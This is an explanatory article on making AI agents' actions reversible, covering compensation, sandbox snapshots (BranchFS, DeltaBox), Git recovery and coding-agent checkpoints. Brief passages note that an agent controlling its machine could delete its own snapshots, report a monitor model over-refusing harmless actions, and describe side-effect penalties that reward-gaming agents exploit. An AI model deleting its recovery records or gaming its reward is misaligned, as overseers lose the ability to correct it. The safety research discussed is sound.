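# Making AI agents' actions undoable instead of forbidding them

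## What it means to undo an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of tool calls, which are requests to a program or service to do something, such as edit a file or send a message. Tool calls change things outside the model, and some of the changes will be mistakes. An organisation that gives research work to an agent can forbid risky actions, require a person to approve them, or set up the computing environment so that someone can undo them. Undoing is probably the least familiar of the three as a safety measure, although most of the techniques for it are old and come from databases and file storage.

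Suppose a machine-learning team asks an agent to find out whether a new learning-rate schedule improves a small model. The agent edits the training script. When the disk fills up, it deletes a folder of logs from last spring's runs. It then starts a training job on rented processors and uploads the results and the trained model to a public page. Agents already do some of this. In *karpathy/autoresearch*, Andrej Karpathy's experiment in agent-led research, an agent edits a training script, runs it and reads the result. If the result is better, the agent commits the change to the version-control system Git. If it is worse, the agent resets the script.

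Restriction means denying the agent the permission or credential that an action needs. Without delete rights the agent cannot lose the logs, but it cannot free the disk either, so its work stops at two. An approval gate stops the action until a person allows it, which works as long as that person is at their desk and can tell from a short request whether anyone still needs the folder. The remaining policy lets the agent act and keeps a way to undo what it did. In *Checkpoints*, the documentation for its coding agent, the vendor Cline argues that users can stop reviewing every change and roll back when something goes wrong, so that the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero". That is about right for the edit at one o'clock but badly wrong for the upload at six.

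### Restoration, compensation and irreversible actions

Restoration undoes an action exactly, so that the earlier state returns in full. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, write this as algebra: an action $a$ is reversible if some other action $a^{-1}$ exists such that

$$\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) \equiv \mathrm{id},$$

meaning that doing one and then the other amounts to doing nothing. Creating a file and then deleting it is their example. Compensation is a further action that makes up for an earlier one without erasing it, such as a correction after a mistaken email, or cancelling a ticket and paying the fee. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can restore or acceptably compensate. Deleting the only copy of a dataset belongs here.

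The difference between restoration and compensation can be small. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' tool calls into five classes by how recoverable they are. Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a table in an SQLite database and then dropped the table. This ordinarily returned the database to its original state, but when the table used SQLite's automatic row numbering, an empty bookkeeping table stayed behind. Hardly anyone would mind, but somebody has to make that judgement, and every compensation involves a similar one. Under Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software designers, a compensating step likewise need not return the data to its starting state. The step can also fail, so Microsoft advises making it safe to repeat.

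Zhai and colleagues conclude that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits its flexibility. Once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, no planner can avoid having to compensate for it. Once it has taken a conflicting irreversible action, no plan can fully satisfy the user. Most of this conclusion follows from the definitions, and it applies only after the action, which a better model might have avoided. The way to reduce these losses is to change the tools, by adding ways to cancel, making actions reversible by default, or moving the irreversible steps to the end of the work.

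### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for restoring a state exactly:

- Somebody has recorded the prior state in full, through a version history or a copy made before the action.
- The actor can already write that state back, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of everything the agent did may provide the record needed to undo an action, but the agent may still lack permission to restore the earlier state and have no way to recall what outsiders have seen.

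The edit to the training script can be undone if Git holds the script as it stood at one o'clock. If a colleague had uncommitted changes in the same file, Git has no copy of them, so the record is incomplete.

Whether the deletion can be undone depends on what the team set up beforehand. If no copy exists, the logs are gone. The team could rerun last spring's experiments and get similar logs for the price of the computing time, which would compensate for the deletion without reversing it. If backups exist and only a storage administrator can open them, the logs still exist, but the agent lacks the authority to restore them. If the agent's own account can restore a saved copy, the deletion is about as harmless as the edit until the retention window closes and the storage system discards the copy.

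The agent can cancel the training job, delete its output and restore every file to its earlier state, but nobody would call the job undone, because the provider, an outside party, has already billed the team for the processors. Zhai and colleagues treat tokens and elapsed time as sunk costs and ignore them when deciding how far to roll back. That is reasonable for their purpose, but for a laboratory the bill may be the job's main effect.

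The agent can easily take the uploaded page down, but restoration fails once even one stranger has downloaded the file. A public correction would be compensation, and its value is uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi class intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible even when the sender can delete the stored message. This seems right, if only because the team usually can't find out who kept a copy. Waghmare and Sufi are less sure about incidental disclosure, such as an automatic notification that goes out when a record changes. They rate such an action by the change to the record, and accept that a stricter reviewer would rate it higher.

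An undo can meet all three conditions and still erase later work. Suppose a colleague fixes a bug in the training script at four o'clock, and at five the agent restores the one o'clock version. If the colleague counts as an insider, all three conditions hold and the restoration is exact, but the fix is gone. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later edit in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's change and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both changed the same line, it left the file as it was for someone to resolve. They therefore want any undo checked for whether the mistake is gone and whether later work has survived. Their files were synthetic, and the later edit was always made before the rollback began,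 so the experiment did not test two writers acting at once.

### The agent's state and the world's state

Zhai and colleagues split an agent's situation at time $t$ into a pair $(E_t, W_t)$. The epistemic state $E_t$ is the agent's context, meaning its instructions, its reasoning so far, and the output of its tools. The world state $W_t$ is everything its actions have changed outside that context. Because the context is only data, a user or a program can always cut it back to an earlier point, but doing so leaves $W_t$ unchanged. For example, if the agent deleted some logs, removing the record of the deletion from its context does not bring them back.

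Truncating the conversation alone can make things worse. If it is cut back to half past five, the agent has no record of the upload and may well upload again. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects in order to constrain what an agent retries after it is restored from a checkpoint. Rolling back the files but keeping the conversation is often useful, because the agent still has a record of which idea failed. Cline offers this as the normal case.

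Zhai and colleagues' algorithm restores the conversation and the world separately. When the user changes the instructions midway, it finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them and truncates the conversation to just before that point. It then reverses or compensates for the later actions in the world, one by one. Over 1,008 runs, the quality was statistically indistinguishable from that of starting again from scratch, and the agent wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The tools were simulated, so the results don't show that a real booking service would honour the cancellation.

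Research on agents seems to have neglected recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents whose state persists between sessions and found that they focused more on storing and retrieving that state than on governing or recovering it. The survey distinguishes outside commitments, such as a half-completed purchase, from the agent's memory, but calls for each commitment to stay traceable to the internal record that authorised it.

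### Snapshots, copy-on-write, branches and checkpoints

A snapshot is a saved record of files, memory or data at one moment, and rollback means returning the system to it. If the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it runs commands, a snapshot of the sandbox can restore the script, and the logs too if they are stored there. It cannot reverse the provider's bill or the public page. These are outside effects, meaning changes in a system or a person beyond the reach of the agent's own snapshots. Restoring a snapshot can also do damage. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an undoable email server built on a storage system where returning to an old snapshot destroyed all the later ones, so the restore itself could not be undone. Brown and Patterson had to write a routine that copied the old snapshot forward instead.

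Copy-on-write can give an agent its own copy of a large body of data using little time or storage. The copy starts as references to the original data, and the storage system saves a new piece only when somebody changes one. If the agent deletes half of its copy, it deletes only references, and the original stays intact. The team can undo all the agent's changes by discarding the copy. This doesn't protect the original if the agent also has a credential for it.

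A branch is a separate line of changes that someone can later merge into the original or throw away. If the agent's edit is on its own branch, the colleague's four o'clock fix goes into the main version. The two changes stay separate until someone merges them, and both still exist at that point. Branching can also apply to the agent's own state. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can branch a session and try another approach while the original conversation stays intact.

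An agent checkpoint is a saved state of the agent's conversation, its files or both. Anthropic's *File checkpointing* describes a mechanism that backs up a file before one of the agent's editing tools modifies it, and treats each prompt that opens a turn as a point to return to. It generally does not reverse changes that shell commands make to files, so if an agent deleted the old logs from the command line, no checkpoint would bring them back. Cline covers more because it saves a snapshot of the project files whenever the agent modifies a file or runs a command, but it covers nothing outside them.

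### Older forms of undo

A database transaction groups several changes so that the database applies all of them or none. The database can roll a transaction back until it commits, which makes its changes permanent. After that, standard recovery can't undo them. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) considers transactions that committed with no error the system could detect but turned out to be mistakes for reasons outside it. An agent's errors are very often of this kind, as when a delete command works correctly but removes the wrong file.

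*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) used compensation to keep long transactions from tying up a database while shorter ones waited. It split a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and let other users' transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. The drawback is that other people can see and act on the intermediate states. If the agent's actions that afternoon were written as a saga, the edit would be paired with putting the old script back, the deletion with recovering the logs, the job with cancelling it, and the upload with a takedown and a correction.

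The order of the compensating actions matters. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), SagaLLM, which adapts the pattern to language-model agents, prepares these actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse after a failure. Zhai and colleagues' pseudocode runs them forwards, which looks like a mistake. In that order, an agent that made a folder and then put a file in it would try to remove the folder first.

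Brown and Patterson proposed undo for server operators, to make their mistakes easier to recover from. They cited estimates that operator error causes roughly 20% to 50% of system outages. Their method has three steps. Rewind returns all of the system's stored state to a point before the damage. Repair lets the operator change anything. Replay then runs the users' logged requests again on the repaired system. The log records what each user asked for, such as deleting a particular message, rather than what the faulty system did in response, so work done after that point survives the rewind.

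Replay can contradict what people have already seen. For example, a repaired spam filter might remove a message that its recipient has read. The email server compares the original output with the replayed output and, where they conflict, usually puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. Brown and Patterson found a better approach for wrongly rejected mail, which is to delay the final rejection, typically for four hours. The server immediately tells the sender that delivery has failed and that it will keep trying, and during the delay the operator can fix the fault and deliver the message. Once the final rejection has gone out, replay no longer delivers the mail, because the sender may have reacted to the rejection. Delaying the public release of the agent's upload in a similar way would keep the upload restorable during the delay.

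### Training the agent to avoid what it cannot undo

Work in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards, has mostly changed the agent rather than the environment. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained two policies together on simulated robots, one to do the task and one to return to the start. Before each action, the method checks the reset policy's estimated value for it, $Q_{reset}(s,a)$. If the value is below a threshold $Q_{min}$, the reset policy takes over instead. When a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this value is the estimated probability of getting back. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. Some manual resets remained because a reset policy that is still learning will miss some dangerous states.

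Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put the cost into the reward. At each step the agent receives $r - \beta \cdot d$, where $r$ is the task reward, $d$ measures how far the current state deviates from some baseline state, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. They want an agent that walks around a vase and still breaks eggs when the task is an omelette. If $d$ only measures whether the agent can get back to the baseline, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much harder each state $z$ is to reach from the current state $c$ than from the baseline $b$, and averages over all $n$ states:

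$$d(c, b) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{z} \big[R(b, z) - R(c, z)\big]_{+}$$

Here $R(x, z)$ measures how easily the agent can reach $z$ from $x$, and the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero, so the agent earns nothing for making a state easier to reach.

The baseline is just as easy to get wrong. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent gains by taking a dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it, because eating is irreversible. As with the colleague's four o'clock fix, this baseline counts other people's legitimate actions as damage. If the baseline is what would have happed had the agent done nothing, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each state with what would have followed had the agent skipped only its latest action, and they run both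 versions forward to catch delayed effects. This removed the bad incentives in their grid worlds, though they do not claim to have found all such incentives.

Both methods protect only as well as the agent has learned its surroundings, and averaging over every reachable state is feasible in a grid world but hardly on a company's servers. A snapshot of the logs works regardless of why the agent deleted them. But a snapshot doesn't help once a stranger has the uploaded file, so protection has to come before the upload.

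## Snapshots of a whole sandbox: BranchFS and DeltaBox

Changes that stay inside the agent's sandbox are the easiest to undo. The organisation controls every file and running program there, so it can save the earlier state in full and restore it without asking anyone. This has been slow, because copying a whole sandbox can take seconds and an agent may issue hundreds of commands in a session. BranchFS and DeltaBox, both published in 2026, avoid most of that delay by saving only what each step changes. BranchFS does this for files, and DeltaBox does it for both files and running programs.

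### How BranchFS keeps changes apart

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, a file system for agents that try several solutions in parallel and keep one. It runs as a program between the agent and the ordinary file system and handles every read and write in the workspace, so it catches changes made by shell commands as well as the agent's own edits. It needs no administrator rights.

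Each branch gets its own directory on disk, called a delta layer, which starts empty. The first time a program in the branch modifies a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the delta layer and changes the copy. When a program reads a file, BranchFS looks in the branch's own layer, then in each ancestor branch's layer in turn, and finally in the original directory, and returns the first copy it finds.

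BranchFS can't remove the original file while other branches still rely on it, so it records a deletion by putting a small marker, called a tombstone, in the delta layer. If the lookup finds a tombstone before a copy of the file, BranchFS reports that the file doesn't exist.

A branch ends in a commit or an abort. An abort discards the delta layer and leaves the parent and the other branches unchanged. A commit applies the branch's deletions to the parent, copies its modified files across, and raises a counter on the parent. Raising the counter invalidates the branch's siblings, which are the other branches that started from the same parent state.

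Suppose a training script crashes on the last, incomplete batch of data, and the agent has three ideas for a fix. It could drop the batch, pad it to full size, or replace the data loader.

1. BranchFS creates branches A, B and C from the workspace, which becomes read-only while they exist.
2. In A the agent edits `train.py` to drop the batch, and in B it edits `train.py` to pad it. Each branch now has its own copy of the script, and neither can see the other's.
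3. In C the agent writes a new `loader.py`, deletes `old_loader.py` and installs a package into the workspace. The deletion is only a tombstone in C's layer, so A and B still have the old loader.
4. The tests fail in A, and the agent aborts it. B and C carry on.
5. The tests pass in C, which commits. BranchFS deletes `old_loader.py` from the workspace and copies in the new loader and the package.
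6. B's tests pass a moment later, but C's commit has invalidated B, so B can no longer commit.

Step 6 discards B, which may have held the better fix, because B's tests ran against a workspace that no longer exists. Copying B's files over C's result could break it without anyone noticing. To get the best fix rather than the fastest, an agent can hold back all commits until every test has finished. Wang and Zheng's accompanying Python library has a pattern for this that scores all the candidates and commits the highest-scoring one. BranchFS can't yet combine two branches.

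Locking the workspace also prevents later work from being lost when the agent commits, because nobody else can save there until the agent has finished. A colleague with a fix at four o'clock would have to wait. This is fine for an agent with its own workspace but a nuisance in a shared directory.

BranchFS can create, commit and abort branches, but it has no operation that reverses a commit. A team could work around this by opening an outer branch and letting the agent run its three attempts in branches nested inside it. The winning attempt would commit only to the outer branch, which somebody could still abort the next morning. However, the original workspace would stay locked overnight.

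### What a branch costs

Wang and Zheng timed BranchFS on a machine with a laptop processor, taking the median of ten trials. Creating a branch took 292 microseconds over a directory of 100 files and 310 microseconds over one of 10,000, so workspace size made almost no difference. Commits took longer when the branch had changed more, from 317 microseconds for 1 KB of modifications to 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB. Aborting took 315 and 890 microseconds for the same two sizes. Routing every read through an extra program cut reading speed to 19% of normal, but an optional mode that lets the operating system serve unmodified files directly brought it back to 82%.

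These tests cover only small changes. BranchFS copies a whole file when it is first modified, so an agent that changed a few bytes of a 10 GB model file would have to wait for all 10 GB to be copied. Wang and Zheng accept this for the small and medium files that agents typically edit, but machine-learning workspaces often hold much larger ones.

More worryingly, if the workspace contains a symbolic link (a file that only points to another location) with an absolute path outside the branch, BranchFS follows it to the real, unbranched file. Research workspaces often link to a shared data directory this way. An agent that cleaned up old logs through such a link would delete the originals, and aborting the branch wouldn't restore them.

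BranchFS also does not manage running programs. Wang and Zheng have designed but not yet built a new Linux system call, `branch()`, that would start each branch's programs in isolation, end them reliably, and optionally branch their memory as well.

### Why files and memory must go back together

Many agents work through a program that stays open between commands, such as a Python session with the project's code already loaded. If the agent edits the training script, reloads it in the session, and then rolls back only the files, the session still holds the edited script in memory, so a test run there would use code that is no longer on disk. If the agent rolls back only the session, it resumes with open files and cached results that match an earlier state of the disk.

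Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, point out that well-known coding agents such as SWE-agent and OpenHands reset the project's files with Git but don't save the running process. The process can be rebuilt by starting again and replaying every command up to the chosen point. Dong and colleagues found that this took about 14 seconds per rollback, with 4% spent copying files, 45% restarting the agent's program and loading its indexes, and 51% rerunning the old commands. Replay also repeats any effects those commands had on outside services.

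### How DeltaBox saves and restores a step

For files, DeltaBox extends overlayfs, a standard part of Linux that presents a stack of directories as one. The top layer is writable and the layers beneath are read-only. Linux normally fixes the stack when it attaches the file system. Changing the stack means detaching the file system first, which is impossible while the agent's programs have files open. DeltaBox's modified version can change the stack while the programs keep running.

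That lets DeltaBox take a snapshot by making the current top layer read-only and putting an empty writable one above it, without copying any files. When the agent next edits a file from a lower layer, the disk's own copy-on-write feature duplicates only the 4 KB blocks that change, whereas BranchFS would duplicate the whole file. To roll back, DeltaBox looks up the chosen snapshot's list of layers and installs it with a new writable layer on top. This takes the same time whether the snapshot is one step old or fifteen.

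A program that opened a file before the switch still holds a reference to the old stack. DeltaBox therefore numbers the switches and stores with each open file the number that was current when the system last looked the file up. If that number is out of date at the next access, the system looks the file up again in the current stack.

DeltaBox snapshots memory on a similar principle, using a Unix operation called a fork, which duplicates a running process. The duplicate shares the original's memory until one of them writes to it, so the fork copies little more than the tables that list where the memory is. At each snapshot, the agent's process forks, and DeltaBox immediately freezes the duplicate as a template while the original keeps working. To roll back, DeltaBox kills the current process, switches the file layers, and forks the template. The new process resumes at the instruction just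 after the snapshot. The template itself never runs, so the agent can return to the same point as often as needed.

Forking breaks programs that hold live network connections because it doesn't copy the background threads that manage them. DeltaBox therefore moves the agent's connections to its language model into a separate process that stays outside the snapshots. It also uses the Linux tool CRIU to write each snapshot's memory to disk in the background. It falls back on that saved image if it has discarded the template, or if the agent's process had other threads or child programs alive when the snapshot was taken.

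To keep the two halves consistent, DeltaBox takes a snapshot only between commands, while the agent waits for the model to choose the next action. It lists the snapshot as usable only once both halves exist, and after a rollback it sends no new command until both halves are restored.

### The DeltaBox evaluation

Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on tree search, where an agent tries an action, scores the result, and goes back to whichever earlier point looks most promising. They used a 30-billion-parameter coding model on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. The searches ran for 30 rounds each, with an average of 26.4 snapshots and 27.8 rollbacks per search. They then replayed the recorded searches on DeltaBox and on E2B and CubeSandbox, two sandbox systems that snapshot an entire virtual machine. Because the agent's choices were identical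 each time, any difference in speed came from the sandbox.

| System | Mean snapshot | Mean rollback | Total time, relative to model and commands alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy files, replay commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms | not reported |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | 1.64 to 1.86 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | 1.74 to 2.04 |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | 1.01 to 1.02 |

In total, a search spends about 40 seconds on snapshots and rollbacks with either E2B or CubeSandbox, and about a third of a second with DeltaBox. Most of DeltaBox's time adds no delay, because the snapshot work overlaps with the wait for the model's reply. When DeltaBox has to use the image on disk instead of a template, a rollback takes 9.29 ms.

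DeltaBox's design relies on each step changing little of the sandbox. On average, a step altered about 0.005% of the files and 12.2% of the process memory, so a system that copies everything mostly copies data it already has. Saving only the changes explains just part of the gap in the table, because E2B and CubeSandbox already do that. They spend much of their time pausing the virtual machine, saving its memory, and waiting for the agent's program to respond after the machine resumes. That wait alone made up 61% of an E2B rollback and 54% of a CubeSandbox one. DeltaBox is faster partly because it never restarts the machine.

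A virtual-machine snapshot includes everything on the machine, while DeltaBox saves only the agent's process and the directory that holds the task's code. If the agent changed a settings file in its home directory, a rollback would not undo the change. DeltaBox also keeps its saved images inside the same virtual machine as the agent. That is good enough for honest mistakes, but an agent that gained control of the machine could presumably delete its own snapshots. A laboratory worried about that would want copies taken from outside the machine.

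### A snapshot for every step

Search and training need this speed more than safety does. Reinforcement learning starts many copies of one sandbox at every training step, and DeltaBox made up to 64 copies in 0.55 to 5.1 ms each. Dong and colleagues calculate from their measured times that the training processors would be busy 95–97% of the time with DeltaBox, compared with 66–67% with E2B and 47–57% with CubeSandbox.

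An organisation that only wants to undo mistakes needs much less, and sandbox snapshots are now fast enough to save one at every step. Its agent takes one step after another and seldom restores a snapshot, so the time a rollback takes hardly matters. Even at E2B's speed, saving a hundred snapshots would add less than two minutes, and with DeltaBox the delay would not be noticeable. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly low overhead for a runtime built on existing Linux tools and an unmodified kernel. The runtime saved files and processes together and added 1–3% to the time agents took on system and database administration.

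Storage is what remains expensive, and memory more so than files. Each frozen template holds on to the memory its branch has since changed. Without any limit, DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots and kept growing until the machine ran out. DeltaBox has three remedies:

- It can skip the memory snapshot after commands that only read, such as searching or printing a file. These made up 77% of the steps in one typical run. A rollback to such a step restores the last full snapshot and repeats the reading.
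- It can cap the number of templates and fall back on the images on disk for the rest.
- It can delete snapshots that the search can no longer select.

The last remedy lets a search algorithm decide how long to keep each snapshot, which would suit a person badly. Somebody who finds on Friday that a results file vanished on Tuesday needs Tuesday's snapshot, even if the algorithm rated that point unpromising. A laboratory could keep the file layers for weeks and drop the memory after an hour, since the files change so little per step. Linux allows at most 500 layers in a stack, but only steps that change a file add one.

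### Whether agents do better when they can roll back

If rollback also helped agents finish their tasks, organisations would have a reason other than safety to install it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with checkpoints that hold both the agent's conversation and its workspace files. An agent that thinks it is stuck can ask for a list of earlier checkpoints, choose one, and write a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files and conversation to that checkpoint and adds the note.

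The test set, MettleBench, has 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent cannot see. When the agent submits its work, a checking program describes only the first requirement it has failed. A run ends in failure if five submissions in a row fail on the same one. Zhuang and colleagues compared four ways of carrying on after a failed submission, with three runs of each:

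| Strategy | What the agent can do | Success, GPT-5.4 | Success, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Repair the current files | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with experiences | Start again from the original files, with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review | Repair the current files, while a monitor model screens each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | Repair, or return to any earlier checkpoint with notes | 87.8% | 51.2% |

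One task shows where the difference comes from. The agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, then build a catalogue of test images, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with valid ones. Under the first strategy, the agent made new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals. Under the second, each restart restored the originals but erased the finished repairs, and the agent never met every requirement at once in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs, and ran the program with the right setting.

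With GPT-5.4, having a safety monitor screen every action cut the success rate almost in half. The monitor was a small model of about four billion parameters, and an unreadable answer from it counted as a refusal. A careful human reviewer would surely do better, and at least one of the monitor's refusals was justified, since it stopped the agent from rewriting a reference file it had been instructed to leave alone. Zhuang and colleagues scored only whether the work got done, so the figures don't measure how much harm the monitor prevented. Still, an approval gate that often refuses harmless actions can keep an agent from finishing its work, while an unused snapshot adds almost no overhead.

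MettleBench probably overstates the benefit of rollback, because its tasks deliberately include ordinary operations that the tools themselves can't reverse, such as rewriting a project's Git history, and the runs had no limit on steps or tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark with 89 tasks, AgentRewind succeeded on 83.1% of tasks. Simply continuing succeeded on 78.7%, about four fewer tasks, and restarting on 70.8%.

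The more useful results come from tests with part of the mechanism missing. With GPT-5.4 on MettleBench, rolling back the conversation but not the files left the agent with a record that didn't match its disk, and success fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents that never rolled back. Restoring the files but keeping the whole conversation gave 65.9%, and restoring both without the note gave 51.2%.

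In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a separate call to the same model, rather than the agent, decides whether to roll back. It reviews the attempt when the agent asks, or on a schedule that becomes more frequent when the attempt seems to be going badly. If the review favours rollback, a selector narrows the history to a range of steps and picks the latest point in that range that avoids the problem. After the rollback, the agent keeps a structured memory of what it learned about the environment and why the attempt failed. The memory leaves out the agent's current situation, because the rollback has just changed it. For example, it can include a note that a door was locked, but not that the agent is holding the key, which may no longer be true.

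They ran three models on household tasks, simulated science experiments and general research questions, and gave every method the same step budget. Averaged over the three benchmarks, their method succeeded on 47.0%, 69.4% and 76.5% of tasks for the three models, 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above the best alternative for each. It came first in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was the strongest model on research questions, where a method that only reflects on its errors scored two points higher.

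Rollback alone helped little. On the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, a plain agent succeeded on 67.9% of tasks, rollback without the memory on 69.4%, the memory without rollback on 70.5%, and both together on 76.8%. An earlier rollback method, GA-Rollback, did worse on average than a plain agent with two of the three models. On the science experiments, it rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for Yu and colleagues' method. Yu and colleagues also prove that the best possible performance of an agent that can return to any earlier point is at least as good as that of an agent restricted to some of them. This follows from having more options, and they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee an agent will choose well.

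The two experiments suggest a moderate gain if files and conversation are restored together and the agent keeps a note of what failed. Both measured finished tasks, and neither counted damage outside the restored environment, so they don't show whether an agent that expects to undo its actions becomes more careless with those it can't undo.

### What a sandbox snapshot leaves out

None of these systems can undo effects outside the sandbox. DeltaBox's separate network process keeps the connection to the language model open during a rollback, but it doesn't undo anything on the remote side. Dong and colleagues consider this harmless for model requests and package downloads, which the agent can repeat, but they leave reversing a write to a remote database to the service that runs it.

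Undoing only the sandbox can then be misleading. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of what it changed. Rolling back the sandbox removes the report but leaves the database changes, so the team loses its only record of what to repair. Guo and colleagues' own system places a program between the agent and the database. The program records how to reverse each change and rejects any request it can't reverse.

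Wang and Zheng propose holding back a branch's outside actions until the branch commits, so that an abort can discard them unsent. This would suit an email or an upload, but it wouldn't work when the agent needs the reply to continue, as with a query to a paid service. They have not built this mechanism, and BranchFS currently lets every outside action through.

Parallel branches can even add charges that discarding a branch won't undo. If the agent's three fixes for the training script each need a test run on rented processors, BranchFS will discard the two losing branches in under a millisecond, but the provider will still charge for all three runs.

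## Version control and checkpoints in coding agents

Sandbox snapshots are simplest when only the agent writes to the sandbox. Many coding agents instead run in a developer's own project folder, where people edit the same files and send finished work to a shared server. Undoing an agent's changes there usually depends on Git, which most software projects already use, and on checkpoints that several vendors now build into their agents.

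### What Git records and what it misses

Git stores a project's history as a chain of commits. Each commit is a snapshot of the files somebody chose to include, with a pointer to the commit before it. A branch is a name that points to the newest commit in a chain. `git add` copies a file's current contents into the staging area, which is a draft of the next commit, and `git commit` records the draft. The team's training script can therefore exist in three versions at once: the last committed one, the staged one and the one on disk.

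Git users can almost always recover anything they have committed, even from a deleted branch, according to *Undoing Things*, a chapter of Git's online handbook. When a user amends a commit, Git writes a new commit and moves the branch to it, but keeps the old one in its database. The user can find the old commit through a local log of where each branch used to point. By default, Git keeps log entries for 90 days, or 30 days for commits replaced by an amendment or similar rewriting. According to Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, Git's clean-up process removes a commit that nothing points to once it is a few months old.

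According to the handbook, work that nobody committed probably can't be recovered once it is lost. Git stores no version of an untracked file, meaning one that nobody has added. Most projects also list files for Git to ignore, typically logs, datasets, trained models and files containing passwords. The folder of old logs that the agent deleted to free disk space would almost certainly be on that list.

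Edits to tracked files are at risk until someone commits them. `git restore train.py` replaces the script on disk with the staged version, which is usually the same as the last commit. An agent might well run this to undo its own failed edit and also wipe out a colleague's edits since that commit. The CSIRO Data School Git lesson *Undoing things* recommends committing first when in doubt. The staging area has no history either. If someone has staged half of their changes to a file and the agent unstages it, the staged version survives for a while in Git's database, but it is unlabelled and someone has to know to search for it.

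An agent that works on its own branch and commits after every step avoids most of these losses, but files that version control ignores still need separate protection.

### Why pushing changes what can be undone

Until the agent pushes its commits, they exist on one machine, and it can amend or discard them without affecting anyone else. Pushing copies them to a server that other people fetch from. This protects the work if the local machine fails, but the agent can no longer withdraw the commits, because anyone who has fetched them has a copy and may have built on them. The usual remedy is `git revert`, which adds a new commit that reverses the old one's changes and leaves both in the history. This form of compensation is adequate for a bad learning rate but not for a password, which anyone with access to the repository can still read in the earlier commit.

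The alternative is to rewrite the history and force the server to accept it, which can destroy other people's work. The manual for `git push` from Git explains this with a small example:

1. The agent and a colleague both start from commit X.
2. The colleague builds commit A on top of X and pushes it, so the shared branch now points to A.
3. The agent has meanwhile built commit B, also on top of X, and tries to push. Git refuses, because B does not include A and moving the branch to B would drop the colleague's work.
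4. If the agent repeats the push with `--force`, the shared branch moves to B. Everyone who starts from it afterwards builds on a version without A.

The agent should instead fetch A, create a merge commit with A and B as parents, and push that. This keeps both commits in the history, and the server accepts the push without force.

A forced push is often recoverable because the colleague's machine still has A. But the colleague has to notice that A is missing from the shared branch, and by then others may have added commits on top of B. Forcing the branch back to A would then drop their work too.

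Git's safer option, `--force-with-lease`, overwrites the shared branch only if it still points where the sender expects. Unless the sender names a particular commit, Git compares the branch with the local machine's record of it. This is risky for agents because a program that fetches updates in the background also updates that record, so the check passes even if nobody has looked at the new commit.

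### Checkpoints in three products

Developers commit irregularly, so several coding agents save files automatically, without touching the project's own Git history. Claude Code does this by default. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, and the agent made by the container-software company Docker do it only if the user turns it on. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* says the feature is off by default because most users never roll back and the stored copies take up a lot of space over time.

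| | Claude Code | Hermes Agent | Docker's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it saves | At each user prompt, for files its editing tools change | Before an edit or a listed shell command, at most once per folder per turn | At the start and end of each turn |
| Where | With the saved conversation | A separate Git store in the home directory | A separate Git store in the home directory |
| Shell commands | Mostly not covered | Covered if on the list | Covered, within the limits below |
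| What it leaves out | Links, and most edits by helper agents | Files over 10 MB, folders of more than 50,000 files | Ignored files, new files over 2 MiB |
| How long it keeps copies | 100 checkpoints, about 30 days after the session last saved one | 20 per project, 7 days after last use, 500 MB in all | No fixed period |

Claude Code's rewind menu lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. It generally can't undo a shell command's changes, except to a file that an editing tool has also modified in the main conversation, because Claude Code already has a backup of that file. Rewinding deletes the files Claude Code created and returns those it modified to their saved contents. If the agent changes the training script at one o'clock and a person fixes a bug in it at four, rewinding to before the agent's change would presumably erase the fix, since Anthropic describes no check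 for later edits.

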